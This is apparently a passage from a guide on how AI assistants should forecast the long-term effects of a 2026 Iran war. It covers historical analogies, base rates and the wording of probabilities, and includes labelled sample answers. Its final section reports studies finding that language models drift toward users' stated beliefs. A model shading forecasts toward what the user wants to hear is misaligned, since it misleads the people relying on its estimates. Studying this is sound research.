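2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five.
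3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible.
4. The experts list likenesses and differences, rate each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the present situation.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a fixed rule, such as adopting the outcome of the case the expert rated most similar.

Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict the outcomes of eight real conflicts, disguising any that people might have recognized. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a standoff in which one country threatened to bomb its neighbor's new dam. For each conflict, the experts chose from three to six possible outcomes.

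| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Experts' own forecasts after listing cases | 42% |
| Outcome of the case the expert rated most similar | 46% |
| The same rule, for experts who listed at least two cases | 56% |
| The same rule, for experts who also had direct experience of the closest case | 60% |

In 22 instances, experts made forecasts that contradicted the cases they had just described. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, whereas the fixed rule would have been right 45% of the time. Long experience in conflict management didn't improve accuracy, and neither did discussing the problem with other people.

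These results are encouraging but tentative. The experiment covered only eight conflicts, and Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the methods at random, so those who could list several cases may have been better informed to begin with. The 60% figure comes from 23 forecasts, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%. The questions were also about how a dispute would be resolved, not about its consequences decades later.

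Forecasts based on cases from the experts' own lives, or the lives of people close to them, were right 49% of the time. Those based on other people's accounts were right 37% of the time, not much better than unaided judgment. This is discouraging for AI assistants, which can list dozens of cases but know all of them from other people's accounts.

The description in the first step can also bias the result. Green and Armstrong later applied the method to climate change and asked for analogies to "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman found the general approach appealing but its execution "disturbingly flawed". Asking about a rise in temperature instead of an "alarm" would invite comparisons with other environmental changes rather than with other alarms.

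### Earlier oil and shipping crises

One of the five questions about Iran was whether at least 80% as many ships will pass through the Strait of Hormuz in early 2029 as in early 2025. Shipowners will also want to know whether Iran will still be charging them. Several past crises are relevant to both questions.

Egypt nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal in July 1956. British and French leaders expected the Egyptians to fail without the company's foreign pilots, but Egypt kept ships moving after the pilots left in September. Britain's prime minister, Anthony Eden, compared Egypt's president with the dictators of the 1930s. When Israel, Britain and France attacked that autumn, Egypt sank ships to block the canal. History and Policy (2016) cites British policy in this crisis as an example of how badly uncritical comparisons can distort decisions.

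The canal reopened after about five months, and by 1958 more ships were using it than before the war. Owners had ordered new tankers during the crisis, and freight rates collapsed once it ended. The lasting change was political, because Egypt kept the canal and its tolls.

The Maritime Executive's *Hormuz Crisis Has Parallels to the Suez Crisis of 1956* (2026), for example, also draws this parallel. The most important difference is the role of the United States, which stayed out of the fighting in 1956 and used financial pressure to make Britain withdraw. In 2026 it is a combatant, and no outside power has similar influence over both sides.

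The Suez Canal closed again when Israel and Egypt went to war in June 1967, and it stayed closed until 1975. Few people expected it to last that long, since the previous closure had lasted only months. But this time Israel's army stayed on the east bank and Egypt's on the west, so the canal became the front line. Even though both closures were of the same canal, a forecast based on the first would have been wrong by more than seven years.

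The larger tankers stayed in use after the Suez Canal reopened, and Egypt had to deepen the canal to win some of them back. Something similar may be starting in the Gulf. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported in October that Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was negotiating long-term contracts for tankers that shuttle oil to other ships.

The most important difference is that ships could avoid Suez by sailing around Africa, while Gulf oil has no sea route except through Hormuz, and pipelines can carry only part of it. Governments therefore have a stronger reason to get Hormuz reopened than they had with Suez.

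**The oil embargo, 1973–74.** In October 1973, Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States and some other countries because those countries supported Israel. Oil prices roughly quadrupled. President Nixon set a goal of doing without foreign energy by 1980, and the economist Milton Friedman predicted that producers couldn't keep the price at $10 a barrel for long. In 1980 the United States imported more oil than in 1973, and the price stayed above $10 for more than a decade.

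The embargo itself ended for the United States after five months. Importing countries kept the defenses they built in response, including emergency oil stocks and, in France, dozens of nuclear reactors. Those stocks helped in 2026, when countries ran them down during the closure, according to Bousso (2026), in *Is Hindsight 20/20?*

During the 1973 embargo, exporters withheld their own oil and gained from high prices, whereas in 2026 most Gulf exporters want to sell as much as they can. The embargo is therefore a poor guide to oil prices after the strait reopens. It is a better guide to what importers will build, especially in Asia, which gets 60% of its imported oil and gas from the Middle East.

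Bousso published the comparison on 26 June, when oil was flowing again, and treated the closure as over. Less than two weeks later, after new attacks on tankers, Bousso wrote in *Hormuz Standoff Risks Chronic Instability for Gulf Oil Flows* that the recovery was turning into "chronic instability". The embargo had a clear end, and the comparison made it easy to assume that the 2026 crisis had one too.

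In the tanker war, part of the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88, the two countries attacked more than 400 merchant ships in and around the Gulf. Many people feared that the Strait of Hormuz would close and oil prices would soar. Ships kept passing through, and in 1986 oil prices collapsed. Traffic returned to normal after the war, but the US Navy kept a larger presence in the Gulf, and Saudi Arabia kept the pipeline to the Red Sea that it had opened in 1981.

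On the surface, this case is the closest match. Neustadt and May's lists might begin like this:

| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| Iran attacked tankers and laid mines | Iran's main enemy was Iraq, and the United States wasn't trying to overthrow its government |
| The US Navy escorted merchant ships | Iran needed the strait for its own oil exports |
| Gulf oil had no other sea route | Insurers raised their prices but kept covering ships |

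In February 2026, a forecaster who looked only at the left column would have expected the strait to stay open. The first two differences probably mattered most. A government fighting for survival may give up its export income to hurt its enemies, and since the US blockade began, Iran has had less of that income to lose.

Some models predicted this early. In Li and colleagues' study of the war's first week, Qwen forecast on 1 March that Iran would use the strait as a weapon even if doing so hurt its own exports. Claude predicted that insurers canceling their policies would effectively blockade the strait even if it stayed physically open.

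Iran's fees could last much longer than these disruptions, which all ended within about eight years. Denmark charged ships to pass between the North Sea and the Baltic from 1429 to 1857, and kept collecting for two centuries after it lost the eastern shore to Sweden. For most shippers, paying was cheaper than fighting. Denmark also gave some countries better terms, and Brookings' *Chokepoints and coercion* (2026) warns of similar favoritism on today's sea routes.

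Denmark's toll lasted partly because other governments accepted it in treaties. It ended after the United States refused to keep paying and the trading nations agreed to compensate Denmark. No government has accepted Iran's fees in a treaty so far, and the US Navy is contesting Iran's control of the strait. If China, India or Japan signs an agreement to pay, an assistant should sharply raise its estimate of the probability that Iran will still be charging in 2036.

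### How language models choose comparisons

Models make some of the same mistakes as officials. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Past Meets Present*, asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B to find historical parallels for 180 events. Twenty had a well-known parallel, such as the 1918 flu for COVID-19. The models sometimes invented events, and they tended to choose cases that involved the same country or people, even if what happened was quite different. When the researchers let a model reject its first set of candidates and try again, it did so only about 10% of the time.

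The model's choice of comparison also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers described the 2021 attack on the US Capitol as a defense of the Constitution, the model compared it to the storming of the Bastille, which began the French Revolution. When they described it as an attempt to overturn a legitimate election, the model chose the Reichstag fire, which the Nazis used to seize emergency powers. A user who asks about "the war to stop Iran's bomb" may therefore get different comparisons from one who asks about "the attack on Iran". To avoid this, the assistant can write its own neutral description of the event before it looks for historical cases.

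In the study, matches improved when the model summarized each event's topic, background, course and result, checked on Wikipedia that its candidates were real, and reconsidered them. But the study's automatic score gives the most weight to how events unfolded and ended, so it can't be used in full on an unfinished war, where the ending is what the user wants to know. The study also didn't test whether better matches lead to better forecasts.

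Both models are now very old, but newer research suggests that surface resemblance may still be a problem. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites a test in which models did well when two stories were alike in both surface and structure, but struggled when the likeness was hidden. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) examined models' internal processing and found that, when models succeeded, they matched corresponding parts of two stories that shared few words. Models can therefore recognize deeper likenesses, though not reliably. A model asked about Hormuz will readily mention the tanker war, but it may need a prompt such as "Who else has charged ships to use a natural strait?" before it mentions medieval Denmark.

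Models don't always use the most recent case as a comparison. Several of those tested on the Iran war rejected the June 2025 strikes as a template, on the grounds that Iran had since become less cautious.

Even with a suitable case, a model can get the facts wrong. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) used questions based on China's imperial examinations to compare models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students. The best models were competitive at historical reasoning but far behind historians who could use reference books at explaining terms and answering factual questions. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) raises the concern that models often recall past events, especially dates, only roughly, and may make confident forecasts from these memories. For example, a model that recalled the first Suez closure as lasting five years would draw the wrong lesson from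 it, even if its reasoning was sound.

An assistant can look up each historical case to avoid inventing events. *The Living Library* (2026) describes a stricter system, built for the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library, that answers questions about modern subjects such as electric cars. It chooses one of 108 curated stories and retrieves letters and book excerpts to go with it. This makes invented events less likely, but a true story can still be a bad comparison.

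It's also hard for a model to reconstruct what people expected at the time, because its training data includes what happened next. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, 2025) warns that models trained in the present may bring present-day knowledge into their accounts of the past, however carefully they are prompted. To find out how long people in 1967 thought the canal would stay closed, an assistant should look for newspapers and company reports from that year.

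### A short test for a comparison

To test a comparison before using it, an assistant should name at least two past cases that ended differently, state the difference that decided how they ended, and use the comparison to make a prediction that could turn out to be false. If it can't find a case with a different ending, it has probably stopped searching too soon.

The two Suez Canal closures are useful comparisons for Hormuz. In 1957 Egypt controlled the whole canal and wanted ships to use it, and traffic recovered quickly. After 1967 two hostile armies faced each other across the canal, and it stayed closed until they reached an agreement. In December 2026, Iran and the US Navy were still contesting who decides which ships may pass, so the second closure is the closer match. If Hormuz follows the same pattern, traffic will not stay above 80% of its 2025 level for three months in a row until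 the two sides agree on rules for passage.

That could easily turn out to be false. Strategic Energy Map cites ship-tracking data showing that crude exports through the strait reached about 77% of their pre-war level in late September without any agreement. They fell to about 60% a week later. If traffic recovers and stays high while the dispute continues, the assistant should drop the Suez comparison.

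## Putting the uncertainty into words

A forecaster can make a sound estimate and still mislead people by how they word it. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable, and the invasion failed. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tell this story before measuring how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are worded vaguely.

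An assistant that has found a base rate and tested its comparisons can waste that work in the same way.

### Telling an informative hedge from an empty one

Above all, a forecast should be worded so that some outcome would count against it. An 80% forecast rules nothing out, but it can be scored. If someone gives the Islamic Republic an 80% chance of surviving until March 2031, their Brier score (lower is better) is 0.04 if it survives and 0.64 if it falls. "The regime could face serious challenges" can't be scored, because it fits both outcomes equally well.

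It also helps to put another crisis into the sentence and see whether it still holds. "The war in Sudan will have far-reaching consequences for the region" is as true as the same sentence about Iran, so readers learn little about either crisis from it. This check can mislead, though. "Iran could go on charging ships to use the strait" fits no other crisis, but only because of the names in it, and "regimes usually outlive their leaders" is very informative even though it fits dozens of countries.

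When an assistant hedges, it should say what the uncertainty depends on and which way each possibility would shift the outcome. "Much depends on whether the ceasefire holds" is incomplete because it leaves out how the outcome would differ if the ceasefire held or collapsed.

| Sentence | Could an outcome count against it? | Would it fit another crisis? | Does it say what the outcome depends on? |
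|---|---|---|---|
| "The long-term effects remain to be seen." | No | Yes | No |
| "Much depends on whether the ceasefire holds." | No | Yes | Yes, but not in which direction |
| "Iran could go on charging ships to use the strait." | No | No | No |
| "Regimes usually outlive their leaders." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Iran's regime will probably last until 2031, though heavy bombing would make that less likely." | Yes | No | Yes |

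A sentence that fails the first check is empty whatever its other merits. The other two checks mainly show how to repair it.

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described the same habits among American intelligence officers. When they couldn't make an estimate, they listed several "ifs", didn't say how likely any of them was, and hoped the reader would keep them in mind. When an estimate was difficult but possible, they often chose an expression such as "apparently", "seems" or "reportedly", which sounded meaningful but left nobody responsible for it. An assistant does this when it writes "observers warn" or "many analysts believe" without saying who they are or whether they have a good argument.

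Kent also objected to doubled hedges. One expression of probability per claim is enough. On his scale, "we believe" and "likely" each meant about 75%, so "we believe it is likely" would literally mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%. Writers almost never intend this, and add the extra words out of modesty. No reader can work out what probability the four hedges in "it seems possible that this may suggest a shift" add up to.

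### What readers take the words to mean

Kent became interested in the problem because of an estimate from March 1951, which called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the other members of the board what odds they had in mind when they approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

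Later surveys found that some words are much less likely to be misunderstood than others. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Slides by Tetlock show readings ranging from 55% to 90% for "probable", from 21% to 84% for "distinct possibility", and from 2% to 56% for "it could happen". "Possible" may be the most ambiguous of the common words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood it to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

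Readers also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event it describes is common or has severe consequences. "A small chance of nuclear war" may therefore sound more likely than "a small chance of higher fuel prices", even if the writer means the same figure by both.

The choice between "likely to stay" and "unlikely to leave" can change the probability a reader infers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports the average probabilities people assign to such words, taken from a review of 20 earlier studies. The figures for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 85%, not 100%. The studies weren't about treaties, but if the averages apply there and readers subtract correctly, someone told that Iran is "unlikely to leave" the Non-Proliferation Treaty would infer a chance of staying about 15 points higher than someone told that it is "likely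 to stay". Negative wording also makes people's readings less precise, so it's usually better for an assistant to name the outcome it expects.

Kent's solution was a chart that gave each phrase a range of probabilities. US intelligence agencies now have an official chart in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, also called ICD 203.

| Phrase | Kent's chart | ICD 203 |
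|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | No separate step | 80–95% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely or probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | No separate step | 5–20% |
| Almost no chance | 2–12% | 1–5% |

An 85% chance is "probable" in Kent's chart and "very likely" in ODNI's. The 80% forecast for Iran's regime falls exactly on the line between ODNI's "likely" and "very likely", so two careful analysts could describe it differently. A chart also helps only readers who have seen it, and an assistant's users haven't.

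Some analysts don't use the official chart either. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, recalls that only a tiny percentage of them followed it. The contributor argues that nobody can forecast human behavior to within five percentage points, and that analysts should use broader categories. But ODNI's "likely" and "unlikely" each already cover 25 points. The contributor also writes that analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the chart and adds in brackets that this means less than 30% of the time, which suggests the phrase wasn't clear enough by itself.

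### How people read a model's words

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to rate the probability conveyed by 11 expressions on a scale from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them higher figures. They put "possible" at about 51%, compared with 37% for people. Their figures for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96%, 11 points more than the human total.

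If a model chooses its words on the same scale, a reader who sees "unlikely" will think the event less probable than the model estimated. When the event is a danger, such as another closure of the strait, the reader gets false reassurance. The gap may be larger for negative words than positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues call that result only suggestive.

They also checked whether models use words consistently by having each model turn a number into a phrase and then, in a separate conversation, turn the phrase back into a number. On average, GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original and Claude Opus 4.5's was within 6.6. Four smaller models missed by more than 26 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time. Developers have since released stronger models, so the problem is probably smaller now for the leading assistants, but it may remain in the small, cheap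 models that many companies put in their products.

*U-Lens* (2026) reviews studies in which a model's hedges affected how much people trusted an answer, how far they relied on it and what they decided. Petridis and colleagues cite research by Steyvers and others, who found that people overestimate how accurate models are, and that longer explanations make them more confident in an answer whether or not it is right. A five-paragraph answer about Iran could therefore persuade a reader more than a one-paragraph answer with the same forecast and evidence.

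### How much accuracy vague words lose

Many intelligence officers have argued that precise probabilities are pointless in politics. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from conveying greater conviction. Friedman and colleagues tested the claim that such precision is pointless, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered topics such as elections, Chinese economic growth and North Korean nuclear tests.

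The forecasters had given percentages. The researchers rounded each one to the middle of a wider band, as if the forecaster had used a vague phrase, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. "We assess that..." means only that something is more likely than not, so it divides the scale into two bands, while low, moderate and high confidence divide it into three.

| Rounded to | All forecasters, average loss | Superforecasters, average loss | Superforecasters, loss on the median question |
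|---|---|---|---|
| Two bands ("we assess") | 31% | 562% | 142% |
| Three bands (confidence levels) | 12% | 236% | 55% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40% | 10% |
| The seven ICD 203 bands | 0.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |

The superforecasters' average losses from rounding look worse than they are because their original errors were often tiny. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance to something that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as high, although both forecasts called the event unlikely. The loss on the median question is a fairer guide, and it is still large when forecasts are rounded into two or three bands.

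The calculation that most people lose almost nothing by using ICD 203 assumes that every reader takes "likely" to mean 67.5%, the middle of its band. Kent's colleagues disagreed by 60 points about a phrase they had approved themselves, so real readers will lose much more than 0.7%.

The results also suggest how exact an assistant should be. Forecasters who could choose any percentage used a multiple of ten 49% of the time and another multiple of five 25% of the time. On average, superforecasters could make use of about 11 bands of probability, each about nine percentage points wide. An assistant that says "81.5%" therefore claims more precision than the best human forecasters have. Rounding very high and very low probabilities, however, hurt superforecasters' scores the most, while for other forecasters it slightly improved the score on the median question, so a forecaster without a good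 record should be wary of saying 1% or 99%.

These forecasts had an average horizon of only 76 days. The losses were similar at the longer horizons in the data, but even those were only months, so the study doesn't show how finely anyone can judge the chances of events in 2031. Rounding long-term forecasts to the nearest five or ten points is a reasonable compromise.

### Numbers or words

There are good reasons for OpenAI's 2025 default of using everyday phrases instead of percentages. Someone chatting about the news may find "a 35% chance" odd, and a number can suggest more precision than the forecaster has. Kent admitted that many readers ignore carefully chosen odds and want only the general idea.

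But the default hides differences that matter to people making decisions. Suppose a shipping firm can pay $1 million now for the right to load oil at a Red Sea port in 2029, and that this will save it $3 million if the Strait of Hormuz is still dangerous then. (The figures are invented.) The firm should pay if the chance of danger is more than one in three. In ICD 203, "unlikely" covers everything from 20% to 45%, so an assistant that writes only "unlikely" hasn't told the firm whether to pay. The expected saving is $750,000 at 25%, which is less than the price, and $1.2 million at 40%, which is more.

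The firm could ask for a percentage, but people who don't know that the assistant has one may not think to ask. A question about a contract is a good example of a context that overrides OpenAI's guideline. There is also little technical reason to prefer words to numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) found that models trained to give numbers did about as well as those trained to give phrases. It notes that people tend to find words more natural and numbers less ambiguous.

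Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numbers to the words instead of replacing them, and this is the best rule for an assistant too. "The regime will probably survive (about an 80% chance)" suits both kinds of reader. Only the main judgment needs a number. An answer with nine percentages is hard to read, and most of them will have little basis.

*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) points out that writers can also give a range. Ranges are best for quantities, such as a price or the size of an economic loss. "Financial and political crises have typically cut output by 4% to 16%" is more honest than "by 10%".

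A range is less useful for a probability. Someone told "between 70% and 90%" should make the same bets as someone told "80%", because the average is the same. The range does show that the estimate is rough, but a separate sentence can do that better by explaining why. ODNI has a similar rule, which forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Likelihood is about the event, while confidence is about the quality of the evidence. Most people would be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, whereas a 50% forecast about Iran's next government would be mostly guesswork.

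When a figure comes from counting past cases, it helps to state it as a frequency, such as "About three in four regimes whose leader died naturally were still in power five years later." The reader can then see which cases the assistant counted and object that an air strike is different.

For casual questions, plain words are enough if the assistant uses a few of them consistently. "Very likely", "likely", "about even", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" cover most forecasts. Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody can estimate, and never to combine it with words like "serious" or "distinct". That is still good advice. A 30% chance of something terrible also needs a number or a fuller explanation because, as Kent noticed, calling it "improbable" makes it sound much less likely than the writer means.

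### The order and length of an answer

An assistant should give its forecast first. ODNI requires analysts to put the main message up front and tells them not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. An assistant that opens with the history of US–Iranian relations makes readers search for the answer, and those who stop halfway may miss it.

The assistant should next give its main reason, so that the reader can judge whether the forecast is well founded. One good reason is usually enough. If the assistant gives six, the reader can't tell which one the forecast depends on.

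Then the assistant should describe the most likely way for the forecast to be wrong, naming the event and how much it would change the probability, as in "renewed heavy bombing would lower the chance to 70%." A hedge like "Of course, unexpected events could change this" is uninformative because it would fit any forecast.

The answer should end with two or three indicators, each with a date, so the reader can update the forecast without asking again.

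The length of the answer should depend on the asker. For a casual question, two or three sentences are enough, perhaps 50 to 80 words, giving the judgment, the reason and, if there is room, one thing to watch. Someone who mentions a decision, asks for reasons or follows up with another question should get about 200 words. The assistant can offer more detail on any part, such as how it chose the past cases, instead of including everything. These lengths are a judgment that none of the studies above tested, but the finding that longer explanations create unearned confidence is a reason to keep answers short. Frightened or partisan askers may need a different approach, which the next section covers.

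### Choosing indicators

An indicator is useful if it's much more likely to appear in one future than in another. News about peace talks usually fails this test. The war began during talks over Iran's nuclear program, according to PBS. In August, Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts that had paused the fighting without producing a lasting agreement. In late September, negotiators in New York discussed a deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). On 2 November, President Trump wrote that a deal "could happen", and oil prices fell by more than 8% that day, according to Gulf News' *US signals 'progress' in talks with Iran to avert renewed war*. A month later the talks were stalled.

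A calculation shows why such news should barely change a forecast. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a lasting deal in 2027. Officials announce progress in 90% of the futures with a deal, but also in 75% of those without one. After an announcement, the chance of a deal is

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.75) = 34%.

Now suppose that the United States lifts its blockade by March in 60% of the futures with a lasting deal and in only 5% of the others. If it does so, the chance becomes

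(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 84%.

An action that requires a government to give something up is usually a better indicator than a statement, because governments are less likely to take such an action unless they mean to go through with the deal.

Even then, the action has to last. In September, Iran offered to reopen the strait within seven days if the United States met its demands, which included lifting oil sanctions and ending the blockade, and by November it was offering to do so within two days. So both sides could carry out a deal quickly and then abandon it, as they did after the June memorandum. "The blockade ends and doesn't return for 90 days" is therefore a stronger indicator than "the blockade ends".

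These four indicators would change some of the forecasts in earlier sections.

| Indicator | Period or deadline | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| The United States or Israel bombs Iran on at least 20 days | January–June 2027 | Lowers the regime's chance of surviving until March 2031 to about 70%; otherwise the chance rises to about 85% |
| The United States lifts its blockade for at least 90 days | 30 June 2027 | Makes a return to normal shipping by early 2029 more likely |
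| China, India or Japan signs an agreement to pay Iran's fees | 31 December 2027 | Makes it much more likely that Iran will still be charging ships in 2036 |
| Gulf states begin building several new pipelines around the strait | 31 December 2027 | Makes it more likely that some oil will avoid the strait even after it is safe |

One event can push two forecasts in opposite directions. Iran International (2026) reported in August that some people in Tehran now consider control of the strait more valuable than a nuclear weapon. If Iran's leaders agree, a deal that takes away this control would help shipping but might make them want a bomb more. An assistant should therefore say which forecast an indicator affects, rather than just calling it "good news" or "a warning sign".

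### Three answers to the Iran question

Suppose that on 4 December 2026 someone asks, "What will the Iran war change in the long run?" A prophecy might read:

> The war has doomed the Islamic Republic, and the regime will fall within five years. Mojtaba Khamenei lacks his father's authority, the blockade is crippling the economy, and Iranians were already protesting before the first strike. Saudi Arabia will become the leading power in the Gulf, and Iran will never again be able to close the Strait of Hormuz. Historians will regard 2026 as the end of the old Middle East.

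"Sealed the fate" suggests certainty, although most regimes that survive the first year after losing their leader last at least another four.

The sentence about Khamenei, the blockade and the protests gives real reasons to doubt the regime will survive. But it leaves out the reasons to expect survival, such as the Revolutionary Guards' preparations and the record of other revolutionary governments. The 80% estimate already accounts for the weak succession, the war and the protests.

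A forecast such as "The regime will fall within five years" is useful because events can prove it wrong, but it expresses no uncertainty. If the regime's true chance of surviving those five years is 80%, this forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.80, compared with 0.16 for a forecast that gives survival an 80% chance (lower scores are better).

Nobody can check whether Saudi Arabia has become "the leading power" without a definition of that phrase. "Never again" has no end date, so events could disprove the claim about the strait at any time but could never confirm it.

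The last sentence adds drama but no information about Iran. It predicts what historians will think, and State Department officials in the 1970s were bad at predicting that even about their own cables.

An empty hedge might read:

> The long-term consequences of the Iran war are complex and multifaceted. Much will depend on whether the ceasefire holds and how regional powers respond. The conflict could weaken the Islamic Republic, or it could strengthen hardliners. Energy markets may see lasting changes, although they have proved resilient in the past. Experts disagree, and it is too early to draw firm conclusions. It will be important to monitor developments closely.

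The opening sentence would fit any war, and most other events.

The reader can tell from the sentence about the ceasefire that two things matter, but not what either would lead to. It is also unclear what "holds" would mean after months of exchanged strikes.

"Could weaken" and "could strengthen" cover both possibilities without indicating which is more likely. Both could also happen, since a weaker state can have more powerful hardliners. The assistant could fix this by choosing one measurable outcome, such as whether the regime is still in power in 2031, and estimating its chance.

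The second half of the sentence about energy cancels the first. It could have read, "Oil prices will probably settle some months after the strait reopens, while new pipelines will stay in use for decades."

"Experts disagree" is true, but the assistant would make it useful by saying what they disagree about, such as whether the blockade can force Iran to make concessions.

The advice to "monitor developments" gives the reader a task without naming a development or a date.

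A good answer might read:

> The Islamic Republic will probably survive the war, with about an 80% chance that it will still govern Iran, under a supreme leader, in March 2031. Ships probably won't return to the Strait of Hormuz in near-normal numbers until Iran and the United States agree on rules for passage. About three-quarters of regimes whose leader died naturally in office were intact five years later. Losing a leader to an air strike in wartime is a harder test, but Iran's government has already lasted nine months. This forecast is most likely to fail if heavy bombing resumes. If the United States or Israel bombs Iran on at least 20 days between January and June 2027, the chance of survival falls to about 70%. Otherwise it rises to about 85%. Ships would return sooner if the United States has lifted its blockade for at least 90 days by 30 June 2027. If Gulf states are building new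 pipelines by the end of 2027, those would keep some oil away from the strait even after it is safe. There is no sound way to forecast who will lead the Gulf in 2046. This answer uses news up to 4 December 2026.

The first sentence answers the question in plain words, and the second adds a number and a date. The phrase "under a supreme leader" makes clear that open rule by the Revolutionary Guards would count as the end of the regime.

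The sentence about ships has no percentage because it relies mainly on a comparison with the Suez Canal after 1967, not on a count of cases. "Near-normal" is too vague to score. For someone in the shipping business, the assistant should replace it with the earlier section's threshold of 80% of 2025 traffic for three months in a row.

The paragraph on other regimes gives one reason and its source. It also includes the caveat that the comparison is imperfect, so a reader who thinks an air strike makes this case very different can choose a lower figure. The 80% comes from the calculation in the section on base rates, which includes adjustments that this answer leaves out but the assistant can explain if the reader asks.

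The paragraph on bombing passes all the checks against empty hedging. Its two figures are also consistent with the main figure, given the 30% chance of heavy bombing assumed earlier.

The other two indicators each have a deadline and a direction. The answer doesn't include an estimate of how much they would change the forecast, because the earlier sections provide no basis for one.

The admission about 2046 covers only one question and comes after the assistant has answered others. The final sentence gives the date of the news, which is especially important while the war continues.

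Someone who asked casually could get just the first paragraph and the date, about 60 words. Under OpenAI's 2025 default, the assistant would also have to drop the percentages. Using "likely" instead would lose fairly little in the main forecast. The paragraph on bombing would lose more, because "still likely" and "very likely" don't show that the difference is about 15 points.

If the same person asks again in July 2027, the assistant should give the new figure and explain why it has changed. ODNI similarly requires intelligence analysts to tell readers when a major judgment differs from the one they published before.

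## When the asker is afraid, about to act or on one side

An assistant should change its forecast when it learns something new about the event, not because of who is asking. If it estimates an 80% chance that the Islamic Republic will survive until March 2031, it should give that figure both to an exile who hopes for its fall and to an oil trader who fears the disorder that might follow. It can still vary the tone and length of its answer and which facts it puts first.

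Askell and colleagues give two examples of how far Claude may go in this direction. Someone with a difficult diagnosis may want to talk about it without hearing the odds that a treatment will work, and Claude can gently find out what they want to know. Someone whose pet died of a preventable illness may ask whether they could have done anything. Claude shouldn't say nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were.

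A user's message can also contain evidence. If a shipping agent mentions that insurers have started covering passages through the Strait of Hormuz again, and the assistant can confirm it, the assistant should raise its forecast of traffic by as much as it would if a newspaper had reported the same fact. A user who says only "I'm certain the regime is finished" has given no such evidence, so the assistant should leave its estimate unchanged.

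### Whether forecasts drift toward the user's view

Language models tend to agree with their users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) measured how often models agreed when users stated a wrong answer as their opinion and gave no reason for it. The average was 63.7%, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1% across models. Models agreed about as often with users who claimed advanced knowledge as with those who said they were beginners.

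Those questions had correct answers. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of forecasts. They showed six models part of a conversation, such as a negotiation, and asked how likely it was to end in a certain way. They also asked whether various actions were moral or culturally acceptable. The models gave one estimate from the evidence alone, another after reading that a named person believed the outcome would happen, and a third after the user wrote that they believed it themselves. Every model shifted its estimates toward the user's belief.

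Atwell and colleagues measured the shifts in log-odds. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and a shift of 0.40 multiplies or divides those odds by about 1.5. The table applies three models' average shifts to the 80% forecast for Iran's regime.

| Model | Average shift toward the user | What a user who expects collapse would hear | What a user who expects survival would hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 77% | 82% |
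| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 73% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 68% | 88% |

These figures are rough. The averages pool all three kinds of question, none about world events, and far stronger models now exist. When the researchers asked each question five times instead of once, Mistral's shift fell to 0.17 and GPT-4o mini's rose to 0.56. But even a 13-point gap would be nearly as large as the effect of renewed heavy bombing in the earlier example.

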